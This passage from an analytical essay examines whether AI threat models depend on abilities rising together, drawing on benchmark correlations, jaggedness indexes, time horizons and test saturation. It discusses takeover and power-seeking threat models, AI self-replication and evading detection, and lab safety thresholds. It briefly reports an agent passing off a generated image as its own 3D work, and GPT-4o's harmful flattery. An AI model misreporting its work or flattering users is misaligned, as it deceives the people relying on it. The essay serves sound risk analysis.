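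*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar path in a month-by-month scenario. A fictional company, OpenBrain, trains Agent-1, a model that is "good at many things but great at helping with AI research". Agent-1 knows more facts than any human and solves well-specified coding problems extremely quickly, but it is bad at even simple long tasks, such as beating a video game it hasn't played before. *AI 2027* compares it to "a scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management". With its help, OpenBrain improves its algorithms 50% faster, so a year's progress takes eight months.

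*AI 2027* doesn't assume an even profile at this stage. The assumption enters later, when a superhuman coder, an AI that can do all of AI research, and superintelligence arrive within months of one another. Eli Lifland, a co-author, told the Lawfare podcast that they "hypothesize" that a superhuman coder would raise research productivity significantly. That is a modest claim about the first step. The next step, from writing excellent code to choosing good research questions, is less secure, because an excellent programmer may still have poor research judgement. In a November 2025 note, Kokotajlo and colleagues added that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, with somewhat later medians.

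The scenario also shows how research might remove weaknesses. OpenBrain generates artificial training data in obscure programming languages when a model is much better at Python, and writes a curriculum to teach the messaging program Slack to a model that fits badly into a company's routines. If AI systems could find such gaps, produce the exercises and run the training themselves, they could repair hundreds of weaknesses at once without any system having to rewrite itself. *Reframing superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, which updates the engineer Eric Drexler's account of superintelligence, points out that language models already generate training data for other language models.

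How far this goes depends on what the repairs require. *AI 2027* gives three reasons for Agent-1's skill at research: the company aimed for it, had a large codebase to train on, and could check code automatically. Many other abilities lack comparable training data and automatic checks. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (April 2025), a conversation with Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, Arvind Narayanan argues that AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real work inside real organisations. This limits the pace, because the data take time to collect and few people want to be the test subjects. A million automated researchers can't make a six-month trial finish in a week, though they might design a better trial or find a way to do without one.

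The claim that automated research will close the gaps in AI abilities is plausible for anything a computer can simulate or check, but much weaker for abilities that depend on slow feedback from people or materials. Forecasters who rely on this claim should name the missing abilities and explain how a research system would get the training data for each.

### The drop-in remote worker

Several threat models use the drop-in remote worker as a milestone, though it isn't a threat in itself. To take over an office job without any change to the workplace, an AI would have to do every task in the job, notice its own mistakes and pick up unwritten rules. Almost by definition, then, the milestone requires all of these abilities at once.

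Narayanan asks Cotra what would make AI abilities more even, given that the newest models at the time were improving mainly in fields with clear right answers. Cotra replies that the change may not be gradual. The large companies most want a truly general system, and they may get one by training on a wide variety of easy domains and relying on the lessons to transfer. After 10 million rounds of video games, an AI might need only 10,000 examples of long real-world work, rather than 10 million, to become a lawyer or an engineer. Cotra also doubts that ordinary unreliability is the real obstacle. Coding ability may already be superhuman while one or two "metacognitive" abilities, such as catching errors and learning from few examples, remain below human level. Once those catch up, much of the rest might follow quickly.

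This is a serious argument for expecting the floor to rise suddenly. Both speakers accept that its weak point is measurement. Outsiders don't know what companies put into training, so it is hard to tell whether a model has learned something new or seen it before. Narayanan tested models by playing rock-paper-scissors and making the model move first. He won every time, and when he asked why he was so good, the reply might be that he could read robot minds. He suspected that better reasoning alone wouldn't fix such a poor grasp of the situation, but he said experimental evidence could change his mind.

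Another difficulty, which Toner raises, is that AI could build a relationship with one person by text years before it could manage a video call full of people with conflicting interests, yet both count as remote work. Toner also describes Anthropic's Project Vend, in which a 2025 Claude model ran a small shop for staff. It stocked and priced goods, but it turned down $100 for drinks that cost $15, invented a payment address and sold metal cubes at a loss. Later models may avoid those mistakes, but the case illustrates how an AI can have most of the abilities a job requires and still be unable to do the job. Toner's main question is whether everything else will already have been transformed by the time a true drop-in worker exists. If it has, knowing when that worker arrives would help little in predicting when the risks begin.

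### Misuse in biology, cyber attack and persuasion

Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that debates about AGI distract people from nearer threats. A biologist who wants to make a new weapon needs only a model with powerful biological abilities, not a general intelligence, and large cyber attacks don't require general intelligence either. According to the article, if progress stays jagged, the first society-wide dangers are likely to come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else.

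The argument is strongest where people already have everything except the one ability that AI provides. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, distinguishes two chemical and biological dangers that are often grouped together as "bioweapons". In one, AI helps a state programme with moderate resources to deploy far more damaging weapons. The state has laboratories and trained staff, so a single gain in design could matter. In the other, AI guides a non-expert through producing and releasing a weapon. The novice lacks nearly everything, so the AI has to make up for missing knowledge, poor technique and the inability to see what went wrong. The novice's plot therefore requires several abilities together, even though all of them count as "biology".

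*AI 2027* blurs the difference between knowledge and practical skill. In the scenario, Agent-1 could offer substantial help to terrorists designing bioweapons because it has "PhD-level knowledge of every field" and can browse the web. A person with a doctorate in virology also has years of laboratory practice, but a model that answers the same questions may have no equivalent. Narayanan asks whether purely cognitive help is what would-be attackers lack, and uplift trials can answer that question.

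The scenario's inference about hacking has fewer steps and is more likely to hold. The training that teaches Agent-1 to write code and use the web by itself also makes it a good hacker, because these skills overlap heavily. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of the scenario's writers, predicts that AI will frighten people with hacking before bioterrorism, partly because progress in coding has been especially quick. Someone who assumed that AI's abilities were even would have little reason to predict which danger would come first.

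Whether a cyber attack needs one ability or many depends on the target. A common argument is that attackers have the advantage because they need to find only one flaw among perhaps a million places to look. Narayanan objects that well-defended systems have several layers of defense, and that defenders can automate the search for flaws too. Karnofsky sets two thresholds, one for speeding up the discovery or use of valuable new software flaws and one for greatly strengthening the cyber operations of a state with moderate resources. Finding flaws takes one strong ability, but an operation against a defended network also involves moving through it, staying hidden and adapting, unless the state's own staff do that work.

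For persuasion, Karnofsky measures danger by effect per dollar, such as how many voters change their minds for a given sum. A campaign already has money, staff and a message, so an AI that is good at persuasion and bad at everything else could be dangerous. As an early, arguable case of such power, Transformer mentions the extreme flattery of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which may have contributed to several suicides. No one planned that harm, and it didn't depend on the model being good at anything besides conversation.

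### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose control of their future gradually, without an attack or rebellion. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) groups several such "systemic" risks, which "don't require any single AI system to behave badly": power concentrating in few hands, mass unemployment, the spread of convincing falsehoods, dependence on AI for thinking people used to do themselves, and present values becoming fixed.

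Some harms require a wider range of AI abilities than others. Floods of false text require only cheap, fluent writing. People become dependent on AI in any task it does well enough that they stop practising. Mass unemployment requires much broader ability, since workers can move to the tasks that AI still does badly. Narayanan expects this movement to continue for decades and compares AI-run companies to companies that couldn't compete without the internet. Cotra describes a less comfortable version, in which human chief executives keep their titles but have to let AI make every decision because their competitors do. That would take broad ability in business strategy, but not in plumbing or surgery. Toner notes that AI advisers could change how powerful people make decisions long before AI can replace those people.

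Grey and Segerie are less careful about individual systems. They suggest that an AI that writes better code "might also write code to replicate itself", and that one that understands human preferences might learn to manipulate people. These suggestions leave out what else would be required. An AI would need code to copy itself onto another computer, but to survive there it would also need access, money and a way to avoid detection.

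### Accounts that begin with uneven abilities

Drexler pictures AI developing as a large collection of services, with no single dominant mind. Each service is good at its own work, and some build better services. *Reframing superintelligence LLMs 4 years* adds that definitions of superintelligence tend to confuse learning with competence. A service can perform superbly without continuing to learn on the job, and a system that learns quickly need not be in charge of anything. AI could therefore progress rapidly and reach enormous total ability without any one system having all the abilities needed for a takeover.

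Others reach similar conclusions on scientific and economic grounds. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, question whether even humans are truly general and argue that AI should specialise. Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* argues that chess misled people because better algorithms and more computing power always improve a chess program. On its account, most important work depends at least as much on knowledge, and knowledge of one business doesn't transfer to another. The result would be many AIs with different strengths, none able to take over.

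In 2025, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the view of "AI as normal technology", which treats AI as comparable to electricity or the steam engine. The Federation of American Scientists places this view between the "mirage" view, that AI is overhyped, and the "autonomous power" view, that AI may escape human control. The risks it associates with normal technology are uneven adoption, fragile systems, people trusting automated advice too much, and dangerous abilities reaching more people. All four can occur with current systems.

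But specialists can work together. *Superintelligence 5* summarises Bostrom's "collective superintelligence" as a group of smaller intellects that interact, which one can improve by adding members or organising them better. In *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and three co-authors, OpenBrain likewise turns into a corporation of AIs under a shrinking number of sidelined humans. Such a group can be more dangerous than any of its members. Suppose one AI scores 2 at hacking and −1 at persuasion, in standard deviations from the human average, and another scores −1 and 2. Each has a floor, or lowest score, of −1. If the pair can give every task to the better member, its floor is 2.

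The calculation leaves out the effort of coordination, and it works only if the members have different weaknesses. If both AIs score −1 at long-term planning, the pair's floor stays at −1 however many copies join. Models trained on similar data by similar methods may well share weaknesses. The answer to Drexler and *Understanding AI* is therefore conditional. Many narrow systems can add up to a broad one if a person or an AI can direct them well enough and they don't all fail at the same things.

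### Why laboratories set thresholds domain by domain

In their safety frameworks, AI companies tie safeguards to specific abilities, whether or not a model has general intelligence. The commitments take the form "if a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place", with a delay if the safeguards aren't ready. By December 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks of this kind. Nearly all the proposed thresholds fell into four domains: chemical and biological weapons, cyber operations, persuasion, and autonomy, which includes automating AI research.

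Karnofsky's criteria for thresholds explain the division. A threshold should rest on a plausible threat model, and threat models differ by domain. It should also guide the design of a demanding final test, or "limit eval", such as whether a model can walk an amateur through a harmless task as hard as making a weapon. An equivalent test for general intelligence is difficult to imagine. Safeguards also differ by domain. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests protects against misuse by its users, and securing the model's files protects against theft, but neither deals with an AI that seeks power for itself.

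These frameworks suit uneven systems well, since one strong ability is enough to trigger a response. But they can still rely on the assumption that abilities advance together. Karnofsky leaves some thresholds off the list because another can serve as an early warning, and uses ability at AI research as a proxy for ability at dangerous research in many other fields. If a system becomes excellent at chemistry before it becomes good at AI research, the warning comes too late. Karnofsky also imagines most future abilities by asking what would follow if an AI had the cognitive abilities of some type of human expert and could be copied many times. A real system may have only half of that expert's abilities, but at ten times the level.

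The companies mostly tested models on tasks much easier than causing a real catastrophe, reasoning that a model that fails an easy task would also fail the hard one. That inference usually holds for people, but it is weak for models like those in Toner's example of the crossing lines. Karnofsky proposes using only easy tests of abilities that the final task requires. This is sound, provided that the developer knows every way of completing that task.

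Some dangers don't belong to any one domain. They include the combination of several moderate abilities, which worries Stix and colleagues, and the gradual harms, in which no single model crosses a threshold. Karnofsky looks for threats with a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion in damage or a nontrivial chance of causing more than $100 billion. This standard can exclude fraud, for example, because banks would probably respond to the first incidents before the losses grew that large. The Federation of American Scientists thinks the most significant threats come from interactions among states, companies and criminals, which a test of one model can't capture.

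### Would warning signs come first?

If abilities arrive at different times, society might see small failures and partial attacks before a disaster. Narayanan expects this, and thinks AI systems will spread and improve gradually enough for people to build up defences, somewhat as an immune system does. He proposes assuming that every model can already escape and copy itself, so that safety never depends on models being unable to do so. He says that if no warning signs appear, the most likely reason is that people weren't measuring the right things.

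Cotra worries that companies will use AI mainly for AI research and release only enough products to keep investors interested. They would have little reason to perfect a personal assistant now if it would be much easier to build after an explosion of progress. The public could then meet a flexible and capable system without having seen its clumsy predecessors. Cotra describes the disagreement with Narayanan as a logical difference between "every" and "first". Narayanan is asking when AI will have replaced people in every job, which depends on the slowest adopters, such as hospitals and courts, while Cotra is asking where the first explosive consequence will occur, which could involve criminals who don't wait for regulators.

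These are the last and first dates of the five-ability model, so each speaker could be right about their own question. Unevenness gives good warning of a danger that requires several abilities at once, because partial versions of it fail in public. It gives less warning of a danger that requires only one strong ability. Cotra's suggestion about metacognition adds a case that neither date describes well. If many dangers depend on the same missing ability, they will become possible together when AI systems gain it, however uneven the systems' abilities were before.

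Narayanan gives three reasons to expect continuity: it is the default, good research can help bring it about, and without it there would be no reasonable basis for policy. The third is a reason to hope for warning signs, not evidence that they will come. He compares costly preparation without any measurable sign to preparing for aliens who might land tomorrow. Cotra had earlier asked him to suppose that the first proper trial finds AI can already talk high-school students through making smallpox. Narayanan would rather control the materials and check buyers' identities, but he accepts that some form of pause in AI development could be justified if the evidence were compelling and the pause would really keep the ability from attackers.

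Cotra answers the comparison with aliens by proposing something measurable. Narayanan says his views would change substantially if outsiders could see inside AI companies and saw AI systems trusted as team leaders and moving large sums of money. He would also be impressed by a general-purpose assistant that overcame the obstacles of reliability, security, context and cost within a year or two, or by any real-world skill an AI had learned almost entirely in simulation. For the same reason, Cotra wants companies to disclose how they use AI internally.

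### How much each threat model depends on even abilities

In the table, "strong" means that the argument assumes a system has the necessary abilities because of its general level of ability. "Partial" means that the argument holds despite some gaps, provided that other gaps close or someone fills them. "None" means that the argument holds for a system with only one strong ability or for ordinary, uneven systems.

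| Threat model or milestone | Abilities required | All together? | Dependence | What remains if abilities are uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by an AI "overall better" than people (Yudkowsky and Soares) | Planning, deception, gathering resources, surviving countermeasures | Yes | Strong | The argument holds for a system good enough at each, but average scores don't date it |
| Extrapolation by school age (Aschenbrenner's chart) | Everything an AI researcher does | Yes | Strong | The separate claim that automating AI research alone would be enough |
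| Drop-in remote worker | Every task in a job, self-correction, learning unwritten rules | Yes | Strong | Heavy automation in firms that reorganise around AI |
| Takeover through superpowers (Bostrom) | One to begin with, several to finish | Only at the end | Partial | A danger whose date depends on the speed of conversion |
| Power-seeking AI (Carlsmith) | Superiority at some powerful tasks, planning, strategic awareness | Yes | Partial | Most of the argument, since weaknesses elsewhere don't matter |
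| AI research leading to superintelligence (*AI 2027*) | Coding, then research judgement, then the rest | In sequence | Partial | Faster research, with gaps closing first where training data are easy to make |
| Many AIs acting as one | Each ability in some member, plus coordination | Across the group | Partial | A danger, unless the members share a weakness |
| Biological attack by a novice | Knowledge, practical guidance, fault-finding, acquisition | Yes | Partial | A danger where other people fill the gaps |
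| Gradual loss of human influence | Varies from fluent writing to broad business skill | No | Partial | Dependence and false information, with less unemployment |
| Weapons work by experts or states | The one skill they lack | No | None | The whole argument |
| Discovery of software flaws | Skill with code | No | None | The whole argument, though attacks on defended networks need more |
| Mass persuasion | Persuasive conversation or writing | No | None | The whole argument |
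| Harms of "normal technology" | Those of existing systems | No | None | The whole argument, and unevenness makes some of these harms worse |

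## Benchmark statistics: do abilities rise together, and in what order do tests saturate?

Several of these threat models would be better supported if AI systems' abilities rose together. Results from benchmarks, which are standard tests given to many models, at first sight suggest that they do. The research group Epoch AI ranked models on each of its benchmarks and compared the rankings pair by pair. The median correlation was 0.73, where 1 means that two tests put the models in the same order and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for pairs from the same field, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different fields. A model's rank in programming therefore predicts its rank in mathematics nearly as well as another mathematics test would.

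### How researchers extract a common factor

The usual method starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The researcher subtracts each column's average and divides by its standard deviation, so that percentages and chess-style ratings are on the same scale. The researcher then finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, called the *first principal component*. With 12 tests, this component would account for 100% of the variation in the table if every test spaced the models identically, and about a twelfth if the tests had nothing in common. Factor analysis, a related method, uses only the variation that the tests share.

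Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used both methods on 12 benchmarks and 96 model configurations (each a model at a particular effort setting). The first component accounted for 79.4% of the variation, and it was the only one larger than random data would produce. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75% with 156 models and 10 benchmarks. Both took their scores from the same leaderboard, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounts for only about half of the variation. That analysis covers a wider range of tests, including video, computer use and a factory-building game, and relies on estimates for many missing scores.

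Some of the common factor reflects when models were released. Newer models do better at almost everything, so a table that mixes old and new models will show high correlations whatever the tests measure. When Zhu removed the trend over time from each benchmark, the first factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. This fall of about 15 points is very uncertain (95% interval: a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall). When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the fall was 24 points. The adjustment also removes real progress, so the adjusted share describes differences between models of about the same age.

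Epoch AI also examined the variation that the first component didn't explain. The second component was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at long computer tasks and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and this focus had not also made its models exceptional at mathematics.

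This matters for the claim that general intelligence will fill the gaps. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Claude's strength in software engineering and weakness in mathematics are slight evidence for the contingent world. In that world, an ability that no developer works on could stay poor while every published score rises. Developers can also repair such a weakness once they care about it. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that the mathematics gap had shrunk to within one point on its index for the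 two latest models it covered.

### The same ranking at different distances from people

A common factor describes how models compare with one another, but a threat model depends on how they compare with people or with the level of ability that a danger requires. The invented scores below, measured in human standard deviations from the human average, show how much these comparisons can differ.

| Invented model | Mathematics | Programming | Visual puzzles |
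|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Middle | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| Newer | 3 | 2 | −1 |

Every test ranks the models in the same order and spaces them equally, so a single factor explains 100% of the variation. Yet each model is four standard deviations better at mathematics than at visual puzzles. The first step of the method removes this difference by subtracting each column's average, which makes the three columns identical. If a danger requires at least average human ability in only one of the three areas, no matter which, the oldest model is already good enough, but if it requires that level in all three, even the newest model isn't.

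The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines dozens of benchmarks into one number, has the same limitation. It gives each model *m* an ability *A* and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D* and a slope *s*, and chooses the values that best fit the known scores:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*s_b* × (*A_m* − *D_b*))).

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the method, compares this to chess websites that rate puzzles as well as players. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A benchmark's difficulty depends only on how models do on it, so a puzzle that any child can solve counts as hard if most models fail it. Epoch AI also publishes separate indexes for mathematics and software, but rescales them to match the general one. A model that scores 155 on both is about equally far along the usual path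 of AI progress in the two fields, but it could still be far better than people at one and worse than them at the other.

The common-factor studies therefore support a narrower claim than the uniform-capability assumption. They give good reason to expect the next model to be better than the last at most of what benchmarks test, but they don't show that it will be good at all of it.

### Measuring unevenness against people

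Morris and colleagues propose a measure that does use people as the yardstick. Their *jaggedness index* starts from the profile of *z*-scores described earlier. They first clip each score at a limit such as 3, so that one vastly superhuman result doesn't swamp the rest. They then take the standard deviation of the clipped scores, *z′*, across the *N* tasks:

*J* = √[ (1/*N*) × Σ (*z′ᵢ* − mean of *z′*)² ].

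A system that is equally far above or below people on every task gets 0. Each of the invented models gets 1.70, although their average scores rise from −0.67 to 1.33.

With two tasks, the index is half the gap between the scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 in mathematics and −1.02 on visual puzzles, so its index is 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.29 and 0.47, so its index is 0.91. Morris and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that Gemini's abilities were becoming smoother, but they use the example to illustrate the method and don't endorse the two tests.

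Two benchmarks are weak evidence, partly because another pair could show a different trend. The two human comparison groups also differ, and Morris and colleagues describe the mathematics group as experts. If the mathematics scores were compared with those of ordinary adults instead, both models would probably reach the limit of 3, and both index values would be higher.

The tests also have maximum scores, which limit the index. The human group averaged 6.24 out of 15 on the mathematics competition with a standard deviation of 3.5, so no model can score more than 2.50 standard deviations above the human average. On the puzzles, where people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, the maximum is 1.57. A model with perfect marks on both would have an index of 0.47 regardless of its other abilities. ARC Prize's *Results* lists several models from November 2026 with 98.5% on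 the same series of puzzles. If one of them also had full marks in mathematics, its index would be 0.50, a third of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The fall would partly reflect real improvement on the puzzles, but further gains in mathematics couldn't raise the index on these tests. Convincing evidence of a trend would require many tasks on which models can still improve, all scored against the same group of people.

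### Time horizons: levels and growth rates

The time horizon is measured in human working time, which avoids arbitrary units. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, first measured it on software and research tasks. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR then estimated it for other fields from nine existing benchmarks. For many of these, METR had only overall scores or rough guesses at how long the tasks take people, so individual results are noisy.

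| Field | Time horizon in 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests, science questions | About 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or a web browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving system | Measured differently | Doubling about every 20 months |

The time horizons differ greatly in length, but most grow at similar rates. If the horizon for computer use starts at one-fiftieth of the horizon for software and both double every four months, computer use needs 5.6 doublings, or about 23 months, to reach software's current level. METR also put the delay at about two years. The ratio between the two horizons stays constant, so a forecaster who treats them as equal makes a fixed error of about two years. The self-driving horizon grows more slowly, so the ratio of software's horizon to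 self-driving's would increase about fivefold every year, and the forecaster's error would keep growing.

Later results suggest that computer use lagged only temporarily. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists a score of 89.3% for Fable 5.2 on part of OSWorld 2.1, a later version of one of the benchmarks METR used. The original weakness may have been due largely to inaccurate mouse clicks, which accounted for 75% of the failures examined in the first OSWorld study.

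Even within software, a horizon is an average over strengths and weaknesses. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and sometimes succeeded at the rest. Of two tasks that take people equally long, one can therefore be much harder for a model than the other, which makes it hard to infer from the horizon which parts of a job AI can take over.

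The measure also becomes less precise as models improve. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under 2 hours to more than 20 hours. It now regards any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable. METR has since helped build a test called MirrorCode, in which models can spend weeks rebuilding real programs. The best score was 56%, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

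### Which tests saturate first

A benchmark *saturates* when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Researchers measure saturation in different ways. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) tests whether the differences between leading models are still statistically reliable. Zhu reports that nearly half of the 60 benchmarks in that study had saturated, and that older benchmarks were more likely to have done so. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) counts a benchmark as solved once any model reaches 80%. By that standard, most of the tests solved by late 2025 covered common sense, mathematics, general knowledge and reading, while few models had passed 80% on programming tests.

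On the four tests below, the earlier scores were far below 80%, but all have since risen quickly.

| Test | What a system has to do | Earlier best or leading score | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert questions from many disciplines | 8% (January 2025) | 74.2%, with tools |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Work out the rule behind a visual puzzle | 24% (November 2025, in a low-cost contest) | 95.8% |
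| ARC-AGI-3 | Learn unfamiliar games without instructions | 0.43% (spring 2026) | 100% |
| Remote Labor Index | Complete real freelance projects | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% |

Phan and colleagues, who introduced Humanity's Last Exam, reported the 8%. By mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 53%, although it refused to answer 9% of the questions, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. Anthropic reports that the model's successors scored 65.6% and then 74.2%. GPT-6 Astra scores 57.2%, so the exam still separates the leading models.

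AI models went from almost complete failure on ARC-AGI-3 to solving it in a few months. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 both scored below 0.5% in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% on 9 July, and GPT-6 scored 99.95% on 2 September, 55 days later. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6's high score depends on the software around the model. GPT-6 scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software, which carries forward only the notes a model chooses to write. It scored 99.9% with software that also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves. A low score can therefore reflect the test set-up as much as the model's ability.

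The smaller models on ARC Prize's list have scores like those in the invented table. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on the original ARC-AGI puzzles, 81.7% on the second set and 2.55% on the games. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 89%, 61.3% and 2.82%. Better models tend to do better on all three tests, as we would expect from a common factor, but a model can score close to 100% on one test and close to zero on another.

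The Remote Labor Index, built by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, gives AI agents paid projects that freelancers have already completed, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with the professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 reached 15.8%, up from an earlier score of 2.5%. Part of this rise came from a better set-up, which gave agents a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours for each project, and a second agent to criticise their work. Anthropic later reported 17.9% for Fable 5.1 and 41.3% for Fable 5.2, released about ten weeks afterwards.

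The same percentage on two tests can mean different distances from human level. No individual is likely to have the expertise to answer every question on Humanity's Last Exam, so a score well below 100% can still be superhuman. On the Remote Labor Index, a professional as skilled as the one who did the reference work would match or beat that work at least half the time, unless it was unusually good. Human level on that test is therefore probably nearer 50% than 100%, so a score of 41.3% is closer to human level than it looks.

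The order of saturation broadly fits Toner's account of which tasks are easy for AI. Tests made up of written questions with known answers saturated first, while tests of freelance work, where a client has to judge the result, have not yet saturated. ARC-AGI-3 is only an apparent exception. Its players have to discover the goal for themselves, but a computer can still check success because the games are deterministic and have definite endings. Robotics is moving faster than Moravec's paradox would suggest, at least in simulation. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (2026) found that most robot-manipulation tests that were hard at their release saturated within 7 to 21 months. RoboDojo, a newer simulated test, had not saturated at the time, but Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on it, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1.

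### Does a saturated test predict success at the work?

Benchmarks predict fairly well which models will be better at work-like tasks. Zhu predicted each model's score on one of four benchmarks designed to resemble paid work, using the other 11 benchmarks. A simple average explained 77% of the variation between models, and three factors explained 81%. This small gain suggests that one general score leaves out something real, but the gain disappeared when Zhu used a different family of statistical methods.

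The absolute level is much harder to predict. GPT-6 Astra learned the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 more efficiently than most people, using fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels, but it scored only 20.8% on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Fable 5.2 scored slightly lower on the games and almost twice as high on the freelance projects. Saturating ARC-AGI-3 was a poor guide to how much freelance work a model could do. Before anyone solved the test, ARC Prize had said that a perfect score would not prove that AGI had arrived, because the games have a narrow format and lack the open-endedness of the real world.

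The Center for AI Safety found a similar split between ranking and level when it tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge. The judge ranked the models almost exactly as people did, with a correlation of 0.90. But it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people passed 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture from an image generator in place of a rendering of its own malformed 3D model. To catch this, a judge has to open and inspect the 3D file, and AI agents were still bad at operating such software.

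The length of a freelance project didn't predict success either. For the models tested by mid-2026, the success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as projects took people longer. Agents could finish in minutes some digital art and programming projects that would take a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music or trying out a real-time game, which a skilled person does quickly. A time horizon based on software tasks therefore doesn't measure ability at remote work in general.

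Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks in work-like benchmarks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so high scores would not mean that AI could do a whole profession from start to finish. METR reports that models do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole and not only by whether it passes automatic tests. Both findings suggest that estimates of practical ability based on saturated tests will tend to be too high, especially for jobs that need many tasks done well.

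### How the choice of tests distorts the picture

Benchmarks aren't a random sample of the tasks people do, so they can make AI look more or less uneven than it is.

Some choices in test design exaggerate the unevenness. A new test attracts attention when leading models fail it, and one on which they already score 80% is of little use. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends starting scores between 0.1% and 10%, and quotes advice from Ofir Press, who created a well-known programming benchmark, to write questions so hard that a model three times better would still score zero. A collection of tests designed this way will contain more weaknesses than the same number of ordinary tasks. Those weaknesses may then seem to disappear unusually fast, because some low scores were due to awkward software or bad luck in the choice of tasks, and because developers now have a published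 target.

The human baseline can add to the effect. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), people can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. But two to ten people tried each puzzle, and the designers kept only those that at least two had solved, so the 100% is a panel's combined result. In the data that Morris and colleagues used for the original ARC-AGI puzzles, the average person scored 64.2%. A model with that score would appear to have a serious weakness if compared with a panel that solved every puzzle.

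Other choices about what to test hide unevenness. A benchmark needs answers that someone can check, preferably with little effort, and Toner argues that AI improves fastest on such tasks. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) adds that writing hard questions requires people at the limit of human knowledge and answers that can be verified even where experts disagree. Fields without settled answers therefore get fewer tests. METR suspects that researchers also favour fields where they expect progress soon, which would leave slower fields out of its comparison. Only computer use had short time horizons among the fields METR studied, so it couldn't tell whether weak fields generally catch up.

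The two biases affect different parts of a forecast. Tests designed to defeat current models may make a forecaster too confident that a known weakness will last. Forecasts that relied on the early ARC-AGI-3 scores in this way would have been proved wrong within months. The shortage of tests for hard-to-check abilities makes a danger that requires several abilities at once seem closer, because every measured ability is rising. METR notes that its benchmarks test hardly any of the skills needed for management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. It expects the date when AI automates research or the wider economy to depend on the last skills AI acquires. Some of those skills may be ones that no one can yet test easily.

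## The historical record: famous predictions and surveys of AI researchers

Benchmarks show what AI systems could do at a given time, but not what people concluded from those abilities. To test forecasters' reasoning, we need predictions whose dates have passed. These include famous remarks by scientists and economists, and surveys in which hundreds of AI researchers predicted when AI would be able to do the tasks on a shared list.

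### Four famous cases

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who had written some of the first reasoning programs, suggested that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Douglas Hofstadter similarly guessed in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that no mere chess program would ever beat everyone, because a program that good would have general intelligence and might turn down a game to talk about poetry. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining about 200 million positions a second. Chess turned out not to require the rest of human intelligence, so a machine mastered it long before anyone built anything like a general mind.

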